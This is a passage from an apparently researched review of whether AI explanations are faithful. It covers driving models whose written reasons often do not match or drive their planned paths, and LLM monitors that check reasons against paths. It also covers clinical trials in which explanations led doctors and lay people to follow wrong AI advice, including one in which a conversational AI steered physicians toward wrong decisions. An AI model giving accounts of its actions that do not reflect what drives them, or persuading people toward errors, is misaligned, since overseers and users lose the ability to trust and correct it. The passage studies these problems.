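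If the reasons govern the path, these texts should produce five different paths. The points on the emergency path should get closer together as the car brakes, and the two turning paths should curve in opposite directions. If the path comes from the images, all five should go straight through the green light.

The five paths were nearly identical for Alpamayo 1.5, and also for OpenREAD, another driving model. The researchers then hid the camera images, the motion record or both to test whether the text would have more influence when the model had less other information.

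| What the model had besides the inserted reasons | Effect of the reasons on OpenREAD's path | Effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and motion record | None | None |
| Cameras only | None | None |
| Motion record only | Some | None |
| Neither | Clear | None |

Ignoring the false text was the safe response while the cameras were working, because a car that brakes for a nonexistent red light could cause a rear-end collision. But if the words "the light is red" cannot make the car brake, an engineer has little reason to believe that the model's original sentence about a green light made it go. Alpamayo 1.5's result in the last row is harder to defend, because the inserted text was then the only description of the scene, and the path still did not change.

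However, this test used a single scene, and the researchers judged the effects by looking at plots of the paths. The result shows that reasons can be irrelevant to a path, but not how often this happens.

### How far the path moves

In a later, larger study, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested four driving models on hundreds of recorded scenes. They kept the images fixed, edited each model's reasons, and measured how far the new path was from the original, averaged over all its points.

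Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase each set of reasons, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

Effect of the meaning = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

Suppose the model writes that it will nudge left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side of the lane. The researchers change this to nudging right because the truck is blocking the left side, and the path moves by 0.9 metres on average. A paraphrase of the original sentence moves it by 0.3 metres, so the change in meaning accounts for the other 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blank the cameras and measure how far the path moves.

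| Model | Reasons deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.11 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo 1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 3.28 m |

The presence of reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than its content did. Deleting ORION's reasons shifted its path slightly, but telling it to do something different had no more effect than paraphrasing the reasons. ORION was tested on a different set of scenes from the other three models.

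Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of its written reasons. Editing them moved its planned path by up to 0.64 metres, or 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues consider this a weak connection, but blanking the cameras is a drastic change to compare against. The same edit moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

However, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasons had almost no more effect than rewording them. The reasons it wrote for itself apparently made little difference to the path it planned, although false ones could pull it off course. So the reasons an engineer read would usually have had no effect on what the car did.

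These results conflict with the green-light test, in which Alpamayo 1.5 never responded. Yu and colleagues also cite a study, *VLADriveBench*, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasons shape its actions while ORION's do not. Measurements over many scenes deserve more weight than one scene judged by eye. The best current estimate is therefore that Alpamayo 1.5's text has some influence on its path, but much less than its cameras do.

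### Do the reasons at least describe the path?

A model's written reasons could be accurate without affecting what it does. If the model selects a left turn internally and then produces both the sentence "turn left" and a path to the left, the sentence correctly reports the plan, even though deleting it would not change the path.

Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right, and checked whether its planned path ended on that side. On the scenes AutoVLA shared with the Alpamayo models, its path matched its statement in 66 of 74 cases. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance.

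AutoVLA's path hardly responded to the meaning of its reasons, yet AutoVLA was much better at describing where it would go. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both the sentence and the path.

The figures for Alpamayo probably exaggerate the mismatch, because the researchers measured left and right from the car's initial heading. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of that heading. In a case Yu and colleagues describe, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, and its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the initial heading. Relative to the lane, however, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. When people compared 100 of Alpamayo 1.5's paths with its written reasons, taking the road into account, they found 74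 consistent. They had first excluded reasons that were unsafe or did not fit the scene, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

In another test, Manalu and colleagues changed the scene instead of the text. They used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadow and reflections. The model then wrote new reasons and planned a new path. The new reasons never mentioned the erased object. This is encouraging, because a model that repeated stock phrases about trucks would have failed the test. But the path did not always follow the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's written plan changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed roughly the same.

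A model can also drive better without giving better reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026) used 200 scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether each version's reasons fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often brought the path closer to the one a human driver had taken, even when the reasons had not changed or had become worse. One of the study's senior authors also works at NVIDIA, so the criticism comes partly from within the company.

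### Training the reasons and the path to agree

Foutter and colleagues argue that rewarding a model when its final decision matches its path is not enough, because the steps before the decision can still be wrong. A model might describe a clear road, give an obstacle as its reason for changing lanes, and then change lanes. The decision matches the path, but the reason contradicts the description.

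They had their own model write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before planning a path. They then trained a second model, which they named Pinocchio, to check five links:

- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the decision
- whether the path also fits the justification

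Training rewarded the driving model for passing these checks as well as for planning an accurate path. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where it had not trained, all five links held for 61.4% of its outputs, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded mainly for path accuracy and 27.7% for the version that both started from. But path accuracy fell somewhat, with the average error rising from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

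The AI model Gemini judged these results and had also labelled the examples Pinocchio learned from. A systematic mistake by Gemini could therefore affect both the reward and the score, although its judgements agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases.

The team then tested whether consistency helps in rare emergencies by adding hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and wrong-way vehicles to images of 66 scenes. Their model's reasons and path were both appropriate to the hazard in 7.6% of scenes (about five), against 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. The team reports this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down. The images were artificial and none of the models had trained on similar ones, so the low scores may not reflect how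 the models would respond to real hazards.

Rewarding agreement may also make a model worse at identifying what influences the car. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models more than 7,000 questions about those influences, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, while Cosmos-Reason 2, the general model NVIDIA built it from, answered 70.6% correctly. Random guessing would have scored 45.8%. The researchers suspect that the reward for agreement taught Alpamayo to write only reasons that fit ordinary driving. OpenREAD, whose training scored its answers separately from its path, scored only 2.3 percentage points lower than its own starting model.

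This is a hypothesis based on three driving models that differ in many other ways, and nobody retrained Alpamayo without the reward to test it. The scoring also counted answers in the wrong format as errors, which may account for part of the loss. But the concern is reasonable, because a model can make its reasons and path agree either by improving the reasons or by learning to write something safe and familiar that matches almost any normal path.

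### Committing to a decision before planning

Another approach is to build the model so that it has to plan the car's path using a stated decision. In *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026), the model first chooses one of four actions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. Software uses a table to convert this choice into a code, and the planner receives the code along with its own information about the scene.

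The planner could still ignore the code, because in ordinary training data each scene has only one correct action, which the planner can work out from the scene alone. The team therefore gave it several versions of the same scene, each with a different decision. When the decision was to keep going, the correct path continued at the same speed, and when it was to stop, the path ended in a standstill. Only the decision distinguished these versions, so the planner had to use it. Without the additional versions, the plan contradicted the decision at 25% of moments instead of 2%.

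In simulated driving, the finished system's plan contradicted its stated decision 1.8% of the time, compared with 83.5% for an earlier model, MindDrive. When the researchers forced a different decision on the system, its path followed that decision at least 99% of the time. In one simulated journey, MindDrive's stated decision was to maintain a slow or moderate speed, but its plan was to accelerate, and it then hit a pedestrian.

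Although nearly every plan Commit2Drive made matched its stated decision, the car's motion differed from the stated decision at 52.4% of moments. The system makes a new plan before the car has finished carrying out the old one, so a decision to slow down may be replaced before the car has slowed much. A passenger who compared the stated decisions with the car's movement would find them wrong about half the time.

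The commitment also covers only speed, and it describes what the car will do without proving why. "Slow down" could be accurate even if the model decided to slow down because of a shadow.

In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), engineers at the Chinese carmaker XPeng replace a driving model's written reasons with two to six short codes, such as one for holding at a red light and another for yielding to a hazard. They do this mainly for speed, because a car must keep replanning and writing full sentences takes too long. The planner uses the codes to choose the car's path, but it also has access to information from the cameras, so here too the path may depend on something the codes leave out.

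### Monitors that compare the reasons with the path

A separate program can also check each plan while the car drives. Yu and colleagues built several such monitors. They collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths by running Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real drives.

The researchers first checked whether the reasons were reliable enough to compare. Human annotators judged 50 of the 150 unreliable, usually because the images did not support a claim about the scene, such as that a car in the next lane was directly ahead. Reasons for following another car or keeping in lane were fairly reliable, but only 16 of the 42 reasons for changing lanes were judged reliable. The researchers selected the scenes for variety, so these are not failure rates for ordinary driving.

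The researchers tested the monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable reasons. In 26 of these, the path did not match the stated manoeuvre. The best monitors gave an AI model the sentence, the points of the path and the position of the lane, and asked it to rate how well they matched. Results depended on which model did the rating.

| Model used by the monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Consistent plans wrongly flagged (of 74) | Typical time per check |
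|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 seconds |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 seconds |

Alpamayo can produce a new plan every tenth of a second, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than 100 metres in the time DeepSeek needs for one check. Jev is fast enough because it picks a rating without writing anything, but it wrongly flagged nearly a third of the consistent plans. When the Qwen monitor raised an alarm only after two mismatches in a row, the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches it caught fell from 88% to 60%.

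Inconsistent paths were unsafe more often than consistent ones (seven of 26, compared with two of 74). With Claude Opus 5.5, the monitor flagged all seven unsafe inconsistent paths, along with 18 of the 91 safe paths. The researchers checked recorded plans and never let a monitor stop the car, so we don't know whether such alarms would prevent crashes.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the stated decision or the path is wrong. When MindDrive's stated decision conflicted with its path on recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues found that the decision was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%. A car that responded to every alarm by following the stated decision would often have replaced a good path with a bad one.

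### When the reasons and the path are both wrong

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would still miss some dangerous plans. Yu and colleagues put together another 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, all with reliable reasons, and five of the paths followed the stated reasons. In their main set of 150, eight of the 17 unsafe paths came with unreliable reasons, which the researchers had removed before testing the monitors. A working car would need a way to filter out unreliable reasons without human annotators.

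Agreement doesn't establish faithfulness either. Foutter and colleagues show that a model that is faithful by their definition would pass all their checks, but that passing does not prove a model faithful. A model could also pass by calculating the path directly from the images and writing a matching account alongside it. Only an intervention, such as changing the decision and checking whether the path changes too, can distinguish this model from a faithful one.

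A model whose plans follow its stated decisions can still drive badly. Commit2Drive's plans almost always followed its decisions, but it completed only 56% of its simulated routes successfully. SimLingo, a model of similar size with different training data, completed 67%, even though its plans contradicted its stated decisions about half the time.

Alpamayo 1.5 wrote "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" while another car was approaching in the lane to its left. A path that followed this instruction could cause a head-on collision, but it would pass any monitor that only compared the path with the sentence.

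## Do explanations help clinicians and patients reject wrong advice?

An explanation that isn't faithful could still lead a doctor to notice an error, and a doctor could miss an error despite a faithful explanation because they don't know how to read it. To test whether explanations help in practice, researchers give people a mixture of right and wrong advice, explain it to only some of them, and compare their decisions. Without people who see unexplained advice, an experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

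### Heat maps of a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians read the symptoms and test results, looked at the chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and another six with a model's predictions. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps with those predictions.

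Three of those six patients had predictions from an ordinary model, and the other three had predictions from models the researchers deliberately trained to be biased. One of the biased models tended to report pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of old age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This should have been an easy test for heat maps, because they pointed to the flaw by highlighting parts of the image that have nothing to do with pneumonia.

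Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the biased models by an estimated 2.3 points, about a fifth of the total. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the improvement could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out a real benefit. Even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

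To use one of these maps, a doctor who sees colour on the collarbones has to know that the colour marks what the model relied on, realize that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model is probably treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them.

### Marking the spot

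Other experiments have found more benefit from visual explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of diseased images recognized and the share of healthy images cleared. Those who saw unexplained advice scored 79.1%, and those who also saw heat maps scored 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups recognized 90.4% of the diseased images, so the whole gain must have come from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that the share of healthy images cleared rose from about 68% to about 77%. Fewer false alarms spare patients unnecessary tests, but they don't help radiologists find lesions they would otherwise have missed.

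A smaller experiment with brain scans found almost no benefit from adding heat maps to AI predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

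Some favourable results don't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice, because participants never received any. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, so a doctor could get a perfect score by always agreeing with it. Physicians were most accurate when the advice came with annotations on the image. Doctors in internal and emergency medicine improved significantly and radiologists only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*.

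A later trial led by the same researcher, Susanne Gaube, did include wrong advice and provides some of the best evidence for annotations. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) describe how 125 clinicians and trainees from ten countries looked for bleeding in the brain on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer plus annotations. The Lancet Digital Health later published the trial. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and that the AI was right in 80% of cases.

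Annotations made participants less likely to reject right advice, and the improvement was clearest on difficult scans that showed a bleed. When the advice was right and annotated, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who is right 80% of the time alone would then be right 88% of the time. Part of this gain comes from the advice itself, because the comparison is with no AI rather than with unannotated advice.

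Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. This is partly because four-fifths of the advice was correct, so participants had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to follow wrong advice. Real systems are also right much more often than wrong, so the finding matters to hospitals. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, also found that ignoring correct advice was more common than following wrong advice.

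Annotations are well suited to correcting underreliance because they let the reader verify a faint bleed the AI has found, but they can't reveal one it has missed.

### Pictures compared with sentences

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, found that the type of explanation given with AI advice on chest X-rays changed physicians' accuracy and their trust in the AI, even when the physicians were unaware of the effect. Asking doctors which explanations they find helpful is therefore a poor way to choose between them.

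In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found a clear gap between what doctors liked and what helped them. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, deciding whether a finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia, was present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They believed they were working with four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

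Participants liked written explanations best and heat maps least. They estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though the two were equally accurate.

Across all 80 X-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. When the advice was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Kayser and colleagues overstate this result when they call it severe overreliance on text. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Across all the wrong advice, accuracy with text also did not differ significantly from accuracy with no explanation.

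Written explanations were clearly worse than no explanation in one situation, when the AI's advice was wrong but the explanation was relatively accurate. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the advice than when they saw no explanation. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, whether or not the AI's suggestion was. An explanation can accurately describe a hazy area at the base of a lung but attribute it to the wrong disease, so checking each statement in the description would only reassure the doctor.

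Explanations helped when right advice came with accurate explanations and wrong advice with inaccurate ones. Participants who then saw text and a heat map together were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. When the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. So a system is safer if its explanations become visibly worse when its answers are wrong. Language models' explanations often don't, because the models can write a fluent case for almost any diagnosis.

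### Lay people judging moles

A person who photographs a mole and asks an AI about it has no medical training to check the answer with. The largest trial to include such people appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. The earlier public version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments.

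In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Everyone who saw its prediction also saw how confident it was. Some saw nothing more, while others received a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by the language model GPT-4V.

AI advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The gains and losses below are in percentage points.

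| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern if explanations mainly make people follow more advice. If a trial had reported only the last column, written reasons would have looked like the best choice, even though they made people worst at rejecting wrong advice. After adjustment for differences between participants, the loss from wrong advice was 4.8 points larger with written reasons than with confidence alone (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

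Written reasons may have slightly helped participants tell right advice from wrong, as well as persuading them to follow it. If participants started out about 70% accurate both on images the AI got right and on images it got wrong, then with written reasons they corrected about 44% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and gave up about 30% of their right answers when it was wrong. With confidence alone, the figures were 28% and 21%. The reasons therefore made participants somewhat more likely to follow right advice and, to a lesser extent, wrong advice, so they were still a worse safeguard against wrong advice than confidence alone.

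For example, the AI classified a harmless but unusual-looking mole as melanoma, and the written explanation was that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a well-known warning sign of melanoma, but a dermatologist would know that harmless moles of this type can be asymmetrical too. A lay person could see in the photograph that the mole was asymmetrical and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

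Xu and colleagues suggest that prose is persuasive because it takes little effort to read. Readers have to interpret a heat map or carefully compare similar images, whereas a paragraph connects what is in the photograph to a conclusion. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and when the AI was right, written reasons had the clearest advantage among explanations rated low-quality. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V's explanations sound confident. More hesitant explanations might have misled fewer people.

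The advice mainly reduced false alarms, raising accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points. Half the photographs showed melanoma, so the overall gain of 6.1 points implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point. The participants were judging photographs of strangers' skin and had no chance to see a doctor, so the results don't show how people would act on advice about their own moles.

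### Physicians who had little to lose

The other experiment seems to show that medical training protects people from wrong advice. It tested 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, on a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, rather than choosing from a short list. Four conditions, including Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin, made up most of the cases. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

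Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to it. Orson Xu, the study's lead author, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, "so a bad explanation gets caught".

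However, without AI the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong could have fallen by at most about 11 points. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen six times as far. The accuracy score also doesn't change when a physician follows wrong advice by replacing one wrong diagnosis with another.

The experiment also had very few cases that could reveal overreliance. Each physician saw about 2.5 cases with wrong advice, or about 380 in all. If physicians working alone would have been right in 11.5% of these, the AI could have overturned only about 44 right answers, or 11 for each type of explanation. The AI's errors may also have been on unusually hard cases, which would reduce the number further. With so few, the experiment could not have detected moderate overreliance.

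The physicians also did not use most of the AI's help. With its advice, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, while the AI was right more than twice as often. Many apparently listed its suggestion second or third, since the share of cases with the right diagnosis among their three answers rose from 16.1% to about 60%. They may therefore have resisted wrong advice because they were cautious about all AI advice, not because they could recognize its mistakes.

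Xu and colleagues gave the same cases to 320 medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. They counted participants as deferential if their diagnoses were right only in cases where the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). But this measure partly reflects ability, because someone who ignored the AI but could not diagnose the two or three cases it got wrong would also count as deferential.

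The same problem affects another of their findings, that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. Among the lay participants, deferential people were 65.8% accurate and the rest were 72.5% accurate. The definition of deferential would produce some of this difference even if everyone followed advice equally often, though the people who most need help may plausibly also be the easiest to mislead.

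Written reasons were the least useful addition for physicians. They raised accuracy by 17.7 points, about eight points less than the prediction and its confidence alone, though chance could explain the difference. They did help physicians judge their own reliability. The correlation between physicians' confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when they are probably wrong can ask a colleague, which the experiment did not allow.

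### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half diagnosed each case alone and then saw it. The other half saw the advice immediately, gave an answer, and then reconsidered that answer with the advice hidden.

The order did not significantly affect the accuracy of people's final answers. The estimated difference was 0.5 percentage points among lay people and 2.0 points among physicians. Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that seeing the AI's advice first led to worse outcomes when the advice was wrong, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing it.

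The evidence for this recommendation is suggestive but weak. When lay people saw the AI first, the share who were deferential rose by an average of 8.4 points, but the increase was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in those who received written reasons. This is worrying because a fluent explanation may anchor even a trained doctor who has not yet formed an opinion. But the groups were small, and the measure of deference partly reflects ability.

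*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, describes one that found the opposite effect, with clinicians performing better overall when the AI's advice came before their own assessment. The results are compatible, because people who follow more of a good AI's advice can become more accurate on average while catching fewer of its errors.

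### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The strongest claim that written reasons help experts reject wrong advice comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 101 US radiologists, who averaged almost 14 years of medical experience, each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They typed their diagnoses in their own words.

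A control group of 24 worked without AI. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4, which the researchers left uncorrected:

- 24 radiologists saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation.
- 30 saw a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification.
- 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

The group with step-by-step reasons was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The unexplained diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians recognize and correct the model's errors.

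Their breakdown does not support this conclusion. It shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI, depending on whether its diagnosis and explanation were right. For the list, the figures refer to the top diagnosis.

| AI's diagnosis | AI's explanation | Little or no explanation | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
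| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, 30.4% of radiologists' answers matched the AI's with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. The reasons did not help radiologists reject wrong advice. The claim that they did depends on a comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong advice much more often with the list than with the reasons. That shows a danger in the list, but a hospital deciding whether to add step-by-step reasons to a bare diagnosis needs the comparison with the diagnosis alone.

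When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step explanation was wrong, radiologists followed 94.0% of the suggestions, slightly more than when the explanation was right. If they had been judging the diagnosis by checking the reasoning, the mistakes should have made them less willing to follow it. They may have recognized the diagnosis from the images, or the detail may have reassured them without their checking it closely.

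The advice also differed, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers. Its step-by-step diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the unexplained diagnosis and 13 for the first diagnosis on the list. The radiologists followed roughly 90% of right suggestions, so one extra right diagnosis in 20 could raise their accuracy by up to about 4.5 points. That could account for much of the 7.2-point gap in their accuracy between step-by-step reasons and the unexplained diagnosis.

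Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with the unexplained diagnosis. Second, they compared only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, the groups scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the unexplained diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, and step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. This comparison is the fairest test of the explanation itself because it holds the correctness of the advice constant, although the researchers point out that it leaves out the cases in which the type of advice mattered most.

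The step-by-step advice was also wrong in only four cases and the list's first diagnosis in only seven, and these were not all the same cases. A particularly tempting wrong diagnosis might have misled radiologists in any format. The most cautious reading is that step-by-step reasons gave radiologists better advice and perhaps encouraged them to follow it when it was right, but there is no sign that radiologists rejected more wrong advice.

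### What expertise changes

Medical students have more training than Xu's lay participants and less than Spitzer's radiologists, and they may be easy to mislead. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomized trial with 111 novice students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Students given misleading explanations were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so they would not have known when to ask for help.

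Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm outweighs the benefit for such students. A trial of this size could easily miss a small benefit, and in practice the balance would also depend on how often the explanations were misleading. But the result shows that a novice can know too little to benefit from a good explanation but enough to be convinced by a bad one.

Jackson and colleagues reviewed how clinicians' expertise affects their use of AI advice, covering studies published up to May 2025 with at least 30 health professionals each. Nine studies found that AI helped experts and less expert clinicians about equally, six found that it helped the less expert more, and two found that it helped experts more. Of ten studies that looked at agreement with AI advice, five found that experts agreed less often and five found no clear relationship. Two studies reported that experts were less likely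 to follow wrong advice.

Experts' caution can explain much of this. An expert who is right most of the time gains little from correct advice, so rejecting more advice avoids some harm and loses little. A less expert doctor who rejects the same amount loses more, because the AI is more often right when the two disagree. Caution therefore helps experts even if they can't tell which advice is wrong.

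There is little evidence that explanations help experts more than other people, even though experts know enough to check the reasons. In one study in the review, explanations helped experts but not others when the AI had low confidence in its advice. In another, experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. Expertise also didn't fully protect Dratsch's mammogram readers from wrong advice. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians seldom noticed when a conversational AI was steering them towards wrong decisions. Explanations also affect individual clinicians differently, as Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues report in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, so an average can hide clinicians who perform worse with an explanation.

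### Why the trials disagree

Thirteen of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance compared with unexplained advice. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, including Jabbour and colleagues' trial, and two found a decline. This is weak support for explanations in general, but the count gives small studies the same weight as large ones and treats an effect too small to detect as no effect.

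The overall scores also combine opposite effects on right and wrong advice. Two studies in the review found that explanations increased the acceptance of right advice. Three found that explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong. However, two found that explanations of wrong advice had the desired effect of lowering clinicians' trust in the AI. Only two of the 45 studies measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

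The task determines how large an effect an experiment can detect. Xu's physicians were wrong so often that bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 general practitioners an easier task. The doctors diagnosed lung diseases from three options, with explanations in the form of decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, but the doctors were right 97.5% of the time with a more reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, which left little room for a better format to help. The format did affect their trust, which was highest for highlighted text.

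Doctors can also verify more of the answer in some tasks than in others. A mark on a scan shows them where to check for a possible bleed, but the stage of a cancer depends on how several findings fit together. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, one type of explanation helped radiologists catch errors about individual lesions, which they could verify on the scan, but did not let them evaluate how the program had used the lesions to assign a stage. This may be why visual annotations did well in the head CT trial, while heat maps of bone density did little to help doctors choosing between three diseases.

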